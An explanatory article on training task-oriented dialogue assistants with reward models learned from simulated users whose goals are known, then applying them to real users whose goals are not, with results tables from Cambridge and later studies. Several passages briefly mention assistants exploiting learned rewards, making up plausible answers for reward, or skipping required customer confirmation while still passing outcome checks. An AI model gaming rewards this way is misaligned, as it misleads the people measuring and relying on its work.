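# Training reward models on simulated users and applying them to real users whose goals are unknown

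## Why can task success be computed for a simulated user but not for a real one?

A task-oriented assistant is a computer program that talks with people to get something done for them, such as finding a restaurant, changing a flight or returning a purchase. At every turn it chooses what to do next, such as asking a question, making an offer, looking something up or ending the call. Its policy is the rule it uses to make this choice, based on the conversation so far. Developers once wrote policies by hand, as flow charts. Many now use reinforcement learning, in which the assistant tries different behaviours and a training algorithm makes the ones that earn more reward more likely.

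In the simplest scheme, most of the reward comes at the end. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, who ran many of the early experiments, gave 20 points for a successful conversation and subtracted one point per turn, so shorter successes scored higher. This scheme requires a way to judge whether each conversation succeeded. Unlike in a board game, where the rules determine the outcome, success in a conversation depends on what the user wanted, and an assistant serving the public has no record of that.

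One remedy is to have the assistant practise with simulated users whose goals are recorded, train a second model on those conversations to recognise success, and then use that model to judge conversations with real users. A learned model that scores conversations for training is called a reward model.

### Users made by a program

*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček et al., 2011) reports that the conventional reinforcement learning algorithms of the time needed around 100,000 conversations, which ruled out training with people. Developers instead used simulated users, which are programs that receive a goal and play the user's side of the conversation.

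The Cambridge group used a design that Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues published in 2007 in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made under uncertainty about the state of the world.) The simulator first draws a random goal using the assistant's own database. The goal consists of constraints, which describe the venue, and requests, which are the facts the user wants to learn about it.

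A simulated user might want a cheap restaurant in the north of town and its phone number. The price and area are constraints, and the phone number is the only request. The program turns these into an agenda, which is a stack of things to say: state the price, state the area, ask for the number, say goodbye. At each turn it takes one or more items off the top. If the assistant offers a place in the south, the program puts a correction on top of the stack and deals with that before continuing. It can also change the goal midway, for instance by relaxing a constraint when the assistant reports that nothing matches. Because the program makes the change itself, it always has a record of the current goal. Schatzmann and colleagues trained a policy on 60,000 conversations of this kind, and no person had to rate any of them.

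Most simulated users today are language models instructed to act as customers. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as u ~ π(u | G, H, a), meaning that the model draws the next user turn u from a distribution that depends on the goal G, the history H and the assistant's latest message a. The paper argues that models prompted this way lose track of parts of the goal in long conversations, so it gives the model an agenda stack much like the one from 2007. The goal exists as data before the conversation starts, with or without the stack.

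### Success depends on the goal and the transcript

Task success is a function s(g, x) of the user's goal g and the transcript x, the full record of what both sides said. It equals 1 if the conversation met the goal and 0 if it did not. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) defines success for a restaurant system as providing all the information the user requested about a venue that satisfies the user's constraints. Their example is the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north.

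Suppose a simulated user asks for somewhere cheap in the north, and the assistant names a restaurant. The user asks for the phone number, the assistant gives it, and the user says goodbye. To compute s, a program looks up the restaurant in the database and checks that it is cheap, that it is in the north, and that the assistant gave the number on file. If all three are true, s = 1. This is an objective label, meaning success computed by checking the conversation against a known goal. The conversation took three exchanges, so the reward is 20 − 3 = 17.

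Suppose a conversation with a real caller produces the same transcript x, but nobody recorded the caller's goal g. If the caller wanted what the simulated user wanted, then s = 1 again. If the caller also needed the address but ran out of patience, or wanted Indian food but never said so, then s = 0 and the reward should have been −3. No function of x alone can be right about all of these callers. The transcript is still good evidence, because people mostly say what they want, but we can only estimate s from it. We could calculate s for the simulated user because we also knew g.

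### A current example: τ-bench

The idea behind the small restaurant check also works for assistants that act on a company's records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. Each task includes, hidden from the agent, a written instruction for the simulated customer and a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make.

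In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. According to the instruction, if only one is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear the savings for both, so only one outcome is correct. The agent must return the bottle, refund a particular credit card, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. The reward is the product of two yes-or-no checks: whether the final database is identical to the annotated one, and whether the agent's messages contain the required information.

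Much of the work is making the goal precise enough for this. If an instruction left out the payment method, the simulated customer might name different cards on different runs, and equally good conversations would leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues ran draft instructions, read the resulting conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with low success rates. Real users do not specify their goals this precisely, and often could not if asked.

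A computed label can still be wrong. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might issue the return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the final database correct. Some benchmarks check more than the end state. ToolSandbox also tests for intermediate milestones and forbidden events, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). The annotations can contain mistakes too. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, made a broad set of fixes to the original tasks when it extended the benchmark in 2026. Sierra reports that frontier models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the automatic reward was largely unrelated to the quality people perceived.

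### Why asking the user does not settle it

Asking a caller whether the conversation succeeded doesn't require knowing their goal, but it yields only a subjective rating. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) describes the problems with these ratings. Callers often hang up as soon as they have what they need. Some of those who stay say yes to be polite, and paid testers worry that a negative answer will affect their payment. Callers can also be sincerely mistaken. For example, someone who received the wrong phone number has no reason to complain until they dial it.

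Gašić and colleagues measured the size of the problem in 2011. They recruited 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and assigned them tasks to complete by telephoning an assistant. A typical task was to find a pub that allows children and has a television, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of each call, the caller pressed 1 if they believed they had succeeded and 0 if not. Because the tasks were assigned, the researchers could also compute an objective label for every call. The main experiment covered 2,960 calls to an assistant that learned as it went. Of two smaller sets of calls, one used an assistant that acted at random and the other used an assistant already trained on a simulated user.

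| Assistant's policy | Calls | Users reporting success | Tasks fully completed | Completed tasks rated successful | Uncompleted tasks rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 114 | 36.3% | 17.7% | 80% | 26% |
| Learning during the calls | 2,960 | 76.9% | 53.8% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on a simulated user | 466 | 85.7% | 63.7% | 94% | 68% |

For the learning assistant, these rates imply that about a third of the reported successes came from tasks the check counted as unfinished. People caught most of the random assistant's failures but accepted most of the trained one's. Gašić and colleagues suggest that irrational behaviour makes failure easy to spot, and that users lean towards reporting success once an assistant behaves sensibly. Ratings are then least reliable for distinguishing failure from success when the assistant has become good enough to need finer correction. Learning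 is also sensitive to such errors. In simulation, wrong rewards in 30% of conversations harmed learning far more than errors in understanding the user at random rates of up to 50%.

The objective label in this experiment is also flawed, because the tester may not pursue the goal on the instruction sheet. For example, the sheet might ask for a cheap restaurant in the north and its phone number. The tester hears the name of a suitable restaurant, forgets to ask for the number and hangs up satisfied. The check returns failure, but the tester reports success, and the assistant did everything it was asked to do. Su and colleagues reported in 2015 that paid testers depart from the assigned goal in this way at least 20% of the time. Some of the gap in the table therefore comes from testers forgetting part of the task rather than from leniency towards the assistant, and the figures do not separate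 the two.

Simulated users were not supposed to forget parts of their goals. Su and colleagues trusted their computed labels because the agenda-based program "meticulously" informs the assistant of everything in its goal. A language model that drops a requirement halfway through a conversation makes the same mistake as a forgetful tester, which is one reason the omissions that Zheng and colleagues set out to fix matter.

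### Keeping only the conversations where both measures agree

The Cambridge group's solution for paid testers was to train only on conversations in which the objective label and the subjective rating agreed. In the 2011 study, Gašić and colleagues trained one policy on 1,952 conversations and another on only the 1,362 of them in which the two agreed. The second policy performed clearly better when they tested both on a simulated user.

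Two years later, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues used the filter during live training in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*. Of 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed the filter. A policy trained on 1,000 calls with people reached a 96.8% success rate in a further trial, compared with 93.5% for the better of two policies trained on simulated users. Because the policies differed in both training partner and reward, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the filter.

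The filter discards many conversations. Su and colleagues needed about 850 in 2015 to obtain 500 usable ones. Its larger limitation is that it compares the user's rating with the objective label, which exists only when the user has been assigned a goal. The filter therefore can't be used for callers pursuing their own goals.

An earlier framework for evaluating dialogue systems had met the same obstacle. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to estimate user satisfaction from measurable properties of a conversation:

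performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs to misunderstandings. N puts the quantities on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression on satisfaction ratings that users gave in an earlier experiment. With these weights, the evaluator can predict satisfaction from the conversation without giving users a questionnaire.

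PARADISE removes the need for ratings, but an evaluator still needs the user's goal, g, to compute task success, κ. The evaluator compares the values that the user and assistant exchanged with a key for the assigned scenario, for example a train from Torino to Milano, in the evening, leaving at eight. If P(A) is the share of values that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by chance, then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)). Without a scenario there is no key, so for the caller who may or may not have wanted Indian food, the evaluator can count the turns and repairs but can't compute κ.

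A developer can run as many simulated conversations as resources allow and get the value of s with each transcript, but conversations with the public provide only transcripts. In 2015, Su and colleagues proposed training a reward model, called a success predictor, on simulated transcripts and their objective labels, then applying it to conversations with real users, where no program can compute s. The success predictor estimates the probability of success from the transcript, without receiving the user's goal as an input.

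## How is a success predictor trained on simulated conversations?

Su and colleagues built their success predictor for an assistant that recommended restaurants in Cambridge from a database of about 150 venues. Callers could narrow the search by area, price range and type of food, then ask for a venue's phone number, address or postcode. They trained the predictor only on conversations with simulated callers.

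### Collecting and labelling the conversations

A success predictor needs both successful and failed conversations in its training data. Su and colleagues obtained both by training several policies from scratch against the agenda-based simulated user. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so its first conversations tend to go badly and later ones improve. After each conversation, a program attached the objective label.

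The policies learned from the Cambridge group's usual reward, whose total over a conversation is called the return:

R = 20 × success − N

Here N is the number of turns, and a turn is one exchange between assistant and user. A success in 6 turns returns 20 − 6 = 14. A failure at the 30-turn limit returns 0 − 30 = −30. Anyone can count the turns in a call from a member of the public, so success is the only part of R that needs predicting.

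In Su and colleagues' 2018 paper, the simulated user and the assistant exchange dialogue acts instead of speech. These are abstract messages such as "inform: area = north" or "request: phone". An error generator corrupts some of these acts to imitate a speech recogniser's mistakes. The training conversations had a semantic error rate of 15%.

### What the network receives

The predictor gets a numerical summary of each turn instead of the words. Su and colleagues chose its contents by considering what a person would need in order to read a transcript and rate it. The summary has 617 numbers:

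- 21 mark the type of dialogue act the user most likely just performed.
- 575 hold the belief state, which is the assistant's running estimate, in probabilities, of what the user wants and what has happened so far.
- 20 mark the assistant's own action.
- 1 gives the turn number as a percentage of the 30 allowed.

Suppose a simulated user has asked for somewhere cheap in the north. The belief state might put 0.9 on cheap and 0.8 on north, with the food type still unknown. It is the assistant's guess at part of the user's goal g, not g itself, and the guess can be wrong. If the error generator turns "north" into "south" and the user never manages to correct it, the belief state would show a user who wanted the south and got it, but the dialogue would be labelled a failure. Su and colleagues also list no feature for the offered venue's database entry, so the network can't repeat the programmed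 check and has to estimate the outcome from how the conversation went.

Conversations vary in length, so Su and colleagues tried two networks that can handle any number of turns. The recurrent network processes one turn at a time and updates a hidden layer of 300 units, which summarizes the conversation so far. After the last turn, an output layer converts that summary into a prediction. The convolutional network arranges the turns in a matrix, slides 50 filters along it and keeps each filter's strongest response, which produces the same number of values regardless of the conversation's length.

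They also tried three prediction targets for the networks. The simplest was success, where the network outputs a probability p and the assistant gets its 20 points if p is above 0.5, so a conversation rated 0.51 gets the same reward as one rated 0.99. Another version treated every possible return as a separate class and blurred the targets, so that predicting 13 when the true return is 14 is penalized less than predicting −30. The last predicted the return as a number, with a squared-error penalty. A predicted return already accounts for the number of turns, so neither of these last two versions subtracts a separate penalty per turn.

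### Tests on more simulated conversations

Su and colleagues trained each combination on 18,000 conversations and again on 1,000, because a developer without a simulator might never collect 18,000 labelled examples. They tested on two sets. The first had 1,000 conversations and matched the training data, with a 15% error rate and about half the conversations successful. The second had 12,000 conversations, 3,000 each at error rates of 0, 15, 30 and 45%, with successes and failures in whatever proportion they occurred.

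With the large training set, every combination labelled more than 93% of conversations correctly. The recurrent network beat the convolutional one in most cases. With only 1,000 training conversations, the version that predicted success directly was the most accurate, and Su and colleagues then used its recurrent form.

They also measured the error in the return, which for the recurrent network was about 3 points on the matched set and 5 on the mixed one. The return is off by 20 points when the success classifier is wrong and exact otherwise, so if e is the share of wrong labels, the root-mean-square error is 20√e, or 4.9 when e is 6%. An error of 5 points therefore means that about one conversation in sixteen has its 20 points wrongly awarded or withheld, and the rest have no error.

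On the matched set, a predictor that always answered "success" would be right about half the time, so 93% is a large improvement. Accuracy on the mixed set is harder to interpret, because even a poor predictor can score high when one outcome dominates. In 2018, Su and colleagues instead reported the F-measure, which combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the predictor found. It was above 0.93 with the large training set. Always answering "success" would give an F-measure of about 0.67 on the matched set.

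Both test sets came from the same agenda-based user simulator as the training data, although the mixed set varied the noise. Simulated failures were also fairly easy to recognize because most ran into the 30-turn limit, while successes were mostly short, as plots in the 2018 paper show. Since the turn number is one of the inputs, some of the accuracy may come from length alone. Neither paper reports how well a predictor would do with only the turn number.

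### Why Su and colleagues expected the predictor to transfer

Their argument relies on the agenda-based user stating its whole goal during the conversation. Let q(x) be 1 if the assistant supplied everything the user asked for in transcript x, and 0 otherwise. Unlike s(g, x), q(x) can be determined without knowing the goal. Because the simulated user asks for everything it wants, s(g, x) = q(x). A network that learns to reproduce the computed labels should therefore learn q, which is defined for any user's call. In 2015 Su and colleagues wrote that they expected the networks to generalise in this way, while the 2018 paper describes this as a hope.

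Replacing s with q is partly deliberate. For the paid tester who forgets to ask for the phone number, s = 0 but q = 1, and Su and colleagues consider q the better signal. But q is also 1 for the caller who wanted Indian food, never said so, and got the wrong restaurant. If the predictor has learned q exactly, an assistant trained on it gains nothing by asking about food and loses a point for the extra turn.

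Even in simulation, the two functions agree only if the user completes its agenda. If a conversation hits the turn limit before the user requests the phone number, s is 0 even if the assistant satisfied every earlier request. The argument also depends on the belief state recording the requests correctly, which it sometimes won't at a 15% error rate. Finally, it depends on the network having learned q, and high accuracy on the two test sets can't rule out that the network learned another rule that gives the same answers on simulated conversations.

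Language models that simulate users have to be deliberately engineered to state their whole task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains simulators with a reward for coverage, which it defines as the share of a task's sub-goals that appear in what the simulated user says. A separate reward favours messages that a classifier labels as human-written. A good simulator can come close to full coverage. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that 98.6% of 2,317 manually inspected simulated messages conveyed the part of the task they were supposed to.

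Some developers choose simulated users who are easy to serve. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes simulated shoppers with "power", "ambiguous" and "confused" personas, and uses the power persona by default so that failures are mainly the agent's fault. This produces clean labels, but a predictor trained on those conversations would have few examples of shoppers who are vague about what they want.

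### Removing the restaurants from the features

Most of the 617 numbers refer to particular areas, prices and cuisines, so a predictor built on them is useless for hotels. Vandyke, Su and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-domain dialogue success classifiers for policy training*, reformulated the inputs so that the predictor could work in a domain it had never met. The 2018 paper gives the sizes:

| Part of the turn summary | Restaurant version | Domain-independent version |
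|---|---|---|
| User's dialogue act | 21 | 21 |
| Belief state | 575 | 38 |
| Assistant's action | 20 | 14 |
| Turn number | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 617 | 74 |

The belief state shrinks the most. For each attribute, the shorter version replaces the full set of probabilities with their normalised entropy, a single number that is 0 when the assistant is certain and 1 when it considers every value equally likely. If the assistant puts 0.9 on cheap and 0.05 each on moderate and expensive, the normalised entropy is 0.36, and it stays the same if the probabilities for cheap and expensive are swapped. Similarly, "ask about the area" and "ask about the food" both become "ask".

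Vandyke and colleagues found that a predictor with no data from the new domain did only slightly worse as a source of reward than one built for that domain. In the 2018 comparison by Su and colleagues, a predictor given a 617-number summary of the conversation did only slightly better on restaurants than one given a 74-number summary. The shorter summary doesn't record whether the caller wanted a cheap or an expensive place. Since the predictor does nearly as well without this information, it probably relies mostly on the course of the conversation, such as how sure the assistant became, what it did and how long it took.

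### An earlier method: Task Completion Transfer Learning

A year before the Cambridge predictor, *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2014) proposed another way to apply what is learned about success from conversations where it can be computed to conversations where it can't. In one example, some testers of an appointment-booking assistant accepted a time when, according to their instructions, they were busy. Only someone with the testers' calendars could see the failure.

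Their own experiment used a restaurant assistant that remembered whether the food, price and area were empty, filled or confirmed, but not the values. Two conversations can then end in the same state, with everything confirmed, although in one of them the assistant misheard the area. El Asri and colleagues scored each conversation as follows:

score = 0.25 × right − 0.75 × wrong − 3 × empty − 0.015 × turns

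A six-turn conversation scores 0.66 if all three items are right and −0.34 if one is wrong, but the assistant can't tell which of these has happened.

The method takes a set of scored conversations where completion is known and finds the final states that occur in both completed and uncompleted ones. It splits each of these into two copies, one for completion and one for failure. It then learns a reward function, and the long-run value of every action in every state, once with the split states and once without. The final reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is:

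R_f(s, a, s′) = R(s, s′) + Q̇(s, a) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward function learned without the split, Q is the corresponding set of action values, and Q̇ is the set of action values learned with the split. The difference Q̇ − Q corrects for what the assistant can't observe. If confirming an item tends to precede completion, the confirming action gives some information about completion, and R_f can use it later even when no one knows whether the task was completed.

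El Asri and colleagues tested this on 1,500 conversations with a simulated user whose behaviour they had fitted to 1,234 recorded human–machine dialogues. They measured how closely each reward function's ranking of the conversations matched the ranking by true score. With 1,300 training conversations, the correction raised the rank correlation modestly, from about 0.85 to 0.87. With fewer than 300, it made little difference. They left comparing policies trained on the two reward functions for later work. The correction averages over many conversations that passed through the same state, whereas the Cambridge network bases its estimate on the whole sequence of turns.

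### What language-model pipelines do with the hidden goal

Developers who train language-model assistants on simulated customers know each customer's goal, and most use it to compute the reward directly. After training, they deploy the assistant without the reward. How much of the reward they could still compute for real customers depends on how the calculation used the goal.

In the strictest pipelines, a program checks the result. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), for example, trains on τ-bench, using its annotated outcomes. This check can't be used with real customers because their conversations have no such annotations. Rules that apply to every customer, such as getting explicit confirmation before a refund, can still be checked, but following them is different from succeeding at the task. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven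 models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries, and the agents passed the outcome check in 69% of runs but passed both the outcome and the process checks in only 14%. A predictor trained only on the outcome labels would learn to score runs as successes even when they failed the process checks.

When success is harder to program, a second language model is given the user's goal and judges whether the assistant met it. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a business assistant that was trained this way and then put into production. Each simulated customer's task is a numbered list of sub-questions. After the conversation, the judge marks each one resolved or not, and the reward is the share resolved. The reward is zero if the assistant made the same tool call twice in a row. When a sub-question needs customer data, the judge may mark it resolved only if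 a successful tool call supports the answer, so the assistant can't gain reward by making up plausible answers. The same small model plays the customer, simulates the tools and judges the conversation, and training never updates it.

This kind of judge can still run on a real conversation, but someone has to write the list. If the judge writes it from the transcript, the list can include only what the customer said or implied, and the verdict becomes an estimate of q. The requirement that answers rest on tool calls still applies, because it depends only on the record of the conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025) also depends on the goal. It writes the reward for a conversation t with goal g as R*(t | g), and scores a single reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and rating the results against g.

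The simulated user can also provide the rating. In *RLVER* (2025), which trains assistants to be empathetic, the simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply, and the final score, divided by 100, is the reward. *RLVER* uses this score instead of a learned reward model because assistants can learn to exploit learned ones. Real users don't automatically produce such a score, so the developer can either ask them for one, which brings the problems of subjective ratings, or train a model to predict it.

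*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) offers a starting point for prediction because its simulators learn from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. They are trained to produce an evaluation of the assistant along with the user's next message. Ratings from a simulator built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 tracked the reference ratings nearly as well as those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger, prompted model. The simulators did better when given a description of the user's intent, but that description came from the conversation itself, so a developer could produce one for a real user.

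### Separate reward models trained on such labels

Some recent work trains a separate model to predict success or the value of a turn. When in use, these models need different inputs than the Cambridge predictor does.

*SWEET-RL* (2025) trains a critic, a model that scores each turn, and gives it information that the assistant never sees, such as the reference solution to the task. The critic's scores then supply the reward for training the assistant. Because the critic takes the hidden information as an input, it cannot score a conversation where that information is missing. Su and colleagues' predictor can score a call from a user whose goal is unknown, because they used the hidden goal only to compute the label.

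*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the Cambridge design. It trains agents for social situations such as negotiation, where each side has a private goal. A language model reads a complete simulated conversation, scores how well the agent met its goal and estimates how much each utterance contributed. Multiplying the two gives a score for the utterance, so a goal score of 9 out of 10 and a contribution of 0.5 give 4.5. The utterance's final label combines this with similar scores for qualities such as relationship-building. A separate reward model then learns to predict these labels from the conversation up to that point, without the partner's goal or the rest of the conversation. Its input still includes the agent's own goal, whereas the goal that counts for a customer-service assistant is the customer's.

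*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) trains a success predictor, Precog-RM, on success labels from three agent benchmarks, including τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The predictor converts each agent action and environment response into a vector, and a small transformer condenses the sequence of vectors into one point. To score a new attempt at a task, it measures that point's distance from the average successful attempt and the average failed attempt at the same task. On τ²-bench tasks held out of training, with about 33 labelled attempts per task for comparison, it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93 to 95% of the time.

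Gill and colleagues then used the predictions as rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the retail tasks. They stopped conversations as soon as the predictor was confident and rewarded the model according to the predicted result. In the setting that saved 47% of the computation, the model's pass rate rose from 20.8% to 31.9%, compared with 35.0% when every conversation ran to the end and received its true reward. With a lower confidence threshold, the pass rate reached only 28.3%. So when the customers are simulated, predicted rewards can replace much of the use of computed ones, though the trained model passes fewer tasks.

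Precog-RM avoids the problem of the unknown goal by comparing attempts at the same task. Because the goal is the same in every attempt, success depends only on the transcript. A real caller's goal appears only once, with no labelled attempts at the same task for comparison. The predictor also did no better than an untrained version of the same network on benchmarks missing from its training data.

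*TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the belief state as input but needs neither a goal nor earlier attempts. Its model estimates, partway through a conversation, whether the conversation will end in failure, and the paper reports useful signals after only a quarter of the dialogue. The model combines the text of the belief state with five numbers per turn, such as how many of the user's requirements keep changing and what fraction of the expected requirements the assistant has filled in. In the paper's example, a hotel search expects an area, a price range and a type of accommodation. If the user has given only the area and the type, the fraction filled in is 0.67, whether the user has yet to mention a price or doesn't care about it.

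## Has it worked when people replaced the simulator?

A trial with people can test whether the success predictor labels their conversations correctly, or whether an assistant trained on those labels helps them. The two results can differ because an assistant may learn useful habits from a predictor that is often wrong. Most of the trials with people tested only the assistant.

### The 2015 trial with paid callers

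Su and colleagues ran the original trial with callers from Mechanical Turk. They trained two versions of the restaurant assistant on live calls, each starting from a random policy. The baseline took its reward from the goal on the caller's instruction sheet and learned only from calls where the objective label and the caller's rating agreed. The other version took its reward from the success predictor, without the sheet, and learned from every call regardless of the caller's rating.

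Learning from a few hundred calls is noisy, so Su and colleagues trained three policies per version, each on 500 usable calls, and averaged the results. Because of its filter, the baseline needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. They then switched learning off and collected 600 more calls, 100 for each policy. Callers reported whether they had succeeded and rated the conversation on a six-point scale, which the paper treats as 0 to 5.

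| Measure (± one standard error) | Baseline, which knew the goals | Trained on the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Callers reporting success | 84.9 ± 2.2% | 89.5 ± 1.7% |
| Average quality rating, 0 to 5 | 3.77 ± 0.087 | 3.94 ± 0.068 |

The predictor-trained version did better on both measures, but the differences could be due to chance. Its success rate was 4.6 points higher, and the standard error of that difference is √(2.2² + 1.7²), or 2.8 points, so the gap is about 1.65 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. The gap in quality ratings is about 1.5 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in success runs from about 1 point worse to 10 points better, which supports the claim that the predictor-trained version is no worse, but not that it is better. Su and colleagues had 300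 test calls per version and would have needed about 820 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.6 points.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. The standard errors are close to what 300 independent calls would give, so they can account for little variation among the three policies in each version. The trial was meant to compare two ways of training an assistant, and it had only three policies trained each way.

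The paper also doesn't report how accurate the predictor was on the 1,500 calls with people that it scored during training, only on simulated test conversations. Because the callers had assigned goals, Su and colleagues could have measured this by comparing the prediction for each call with the objective label and with the caller's own answer.

The result suggests a loose limit on how bad the predictor was. In the Cambridge group's earlier simulations, wrong rewards in 30% of conversations badly damaged learning, so a predictor with random errors at that rate would probably have produced a visibly worse assistant. Errors that callers share are harder to rule out. In the 2011 calls, people rated more than half of the learning assistant's uncompleted tasks as successful. If the predictor also rewarded conversations that only felt successful, the callers who graded the finished assistant would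 have been unlikely to notice. Su and colleagues left objective labels out of the final comparison because callers stray from their instructions, so they had no second measure that could reveal such errors.

The Cambridge group later compared this predictor with a reward model that learned from callers' ratings as the calls came in. Assistants that write free text, instead of choosing among 20 kinds of action, have been tested in different experiments, and their reward usually comes from a language model.

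### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained several copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user, and asked people to compare the results.

Their simulated users get their goals from WildChat. A language model read each recorded conversation and summarized what the person wanted, for example help converting a website to a PDF. The simulated user receives this summary, called the intent, and talks for up to five exchanges with the assistant, which never sees the intent. Two other language models then read the intent and the conversation and score the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores is the reward.

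These judges serve the same purpose as the objective label in the restaurant system, since they are given the user's intent when they score. But the intents were guessed from transcripts, so they leave out any requirement that the WildChat user never revealed.

Suh and colleagues built four simulated users from the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- The plain role-player follows a prompt to act as a human user with the given intent, and writes every user message.
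- The role-player with a real opening starts from the WildChat user's actual first message and improvises the rest.
- The role-player with personas also starts from a real message, and on some conversations gets an instruction such as to be impatient or to make typing errors.
- The fine-tuned simulator starts from a real message too, but its later turns come from a model trained to predict the human side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

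Each one served as the training partner for a copy of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, over roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

For the study with people, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants through Prolific, a service that supplies paid study participants, and gave each $10. Each participant got one of three kinds of writing task: a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chose a specific intent from a list, such as a blog post about taking up a language as an adult, and answered a few questions about it, such as who the readers were. They then wrote at least five messages. Two anonymous assistants answered each message side by side, and the participant picked the better answer and explained why. The conversation continued from that answer.

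With ties counted as half a win, the assistant trained against the plain role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so that training made no difference that people could detect. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% with the assistant trained against the role-player (53.4 to 61.1). At least 90 people judged each pair.

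Participants often described the fine-tuned simulator's assistant as more personal and more attentive to context, though some found its responses too long when they wanted something brief. They liked how thorough the role-player's assistant was but often found its responses stiff and heavy on bullet points. The untrained assistant was concise, which suited short pieces, but it sometimes lost track of earlier details.

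The study measured which reply people preferred, not whether they got the writing they wanted. Because both assistants answered within one shared conversation, each often had to continue from text the other had written. This design compares single replies fairly, but it captures little of the benefit when an assistant's early questions help several turns later. Suh and colleagues also did only one training run for each simulator at a given assistant size, so the confidence intervals cover variation among participants but not between training runs.

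### What happens when the simulator changes

Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with every simulated user to see whether the assistants had adapted to the particular simulators they trained with. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later WildChat conversations with newer chatbots, that no assistant had trained with. The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

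| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
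| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. The assistants trained with the plain role-player and with the fine-tuned simulator look equally good in the top row but are almost 10 points apart in the bottom row. A developer who tested the role-player's assistant only on the role-player would have seen a gain of 20 points and no sign of a problem.

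The gap also grew with conversation length when Suh and colleagues tested with the fine-tuned simulator. Scores fell in longer conversations, and they fell faster for the assistant trained on the role-player with real openings. When they tested with that role-player, the gap stayed about the same at every length. They attribute the poor transfer to the role-players' narrow, cooperative behaviour, which left the assistants unprepared for users who withhold information or phrase things ambiguously.

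That explanation fits the differences between the trained assistants, but the scores also suggest a problem with the judges. Even with the fine-tuned simulators as users, the judges scored the assistant trained with the plain role-player 12 points above the untrained one, while people couldn't tell which of the two was better. Unfamiliar user behaviour can't explain this, because the 12-point gain remained when the simulated users were more realistic. The writing tasks that people did may have been unusual, since the judges' scores cover every topic in WildChat. If they weren't, the judges were rewarding something that people didn't value, even though the judges could see the user's intent.

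### Tests on recorded requests

Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 WildChat conversations kept out of training. The assistant receives a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three language models not used in training check the reply against a list of about 11 criteria written for that conversation. One criterion is whether the reply acknowledges that the user disliked all but one of the suggested television shows.

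| Training | Criteria satisfied | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player, personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

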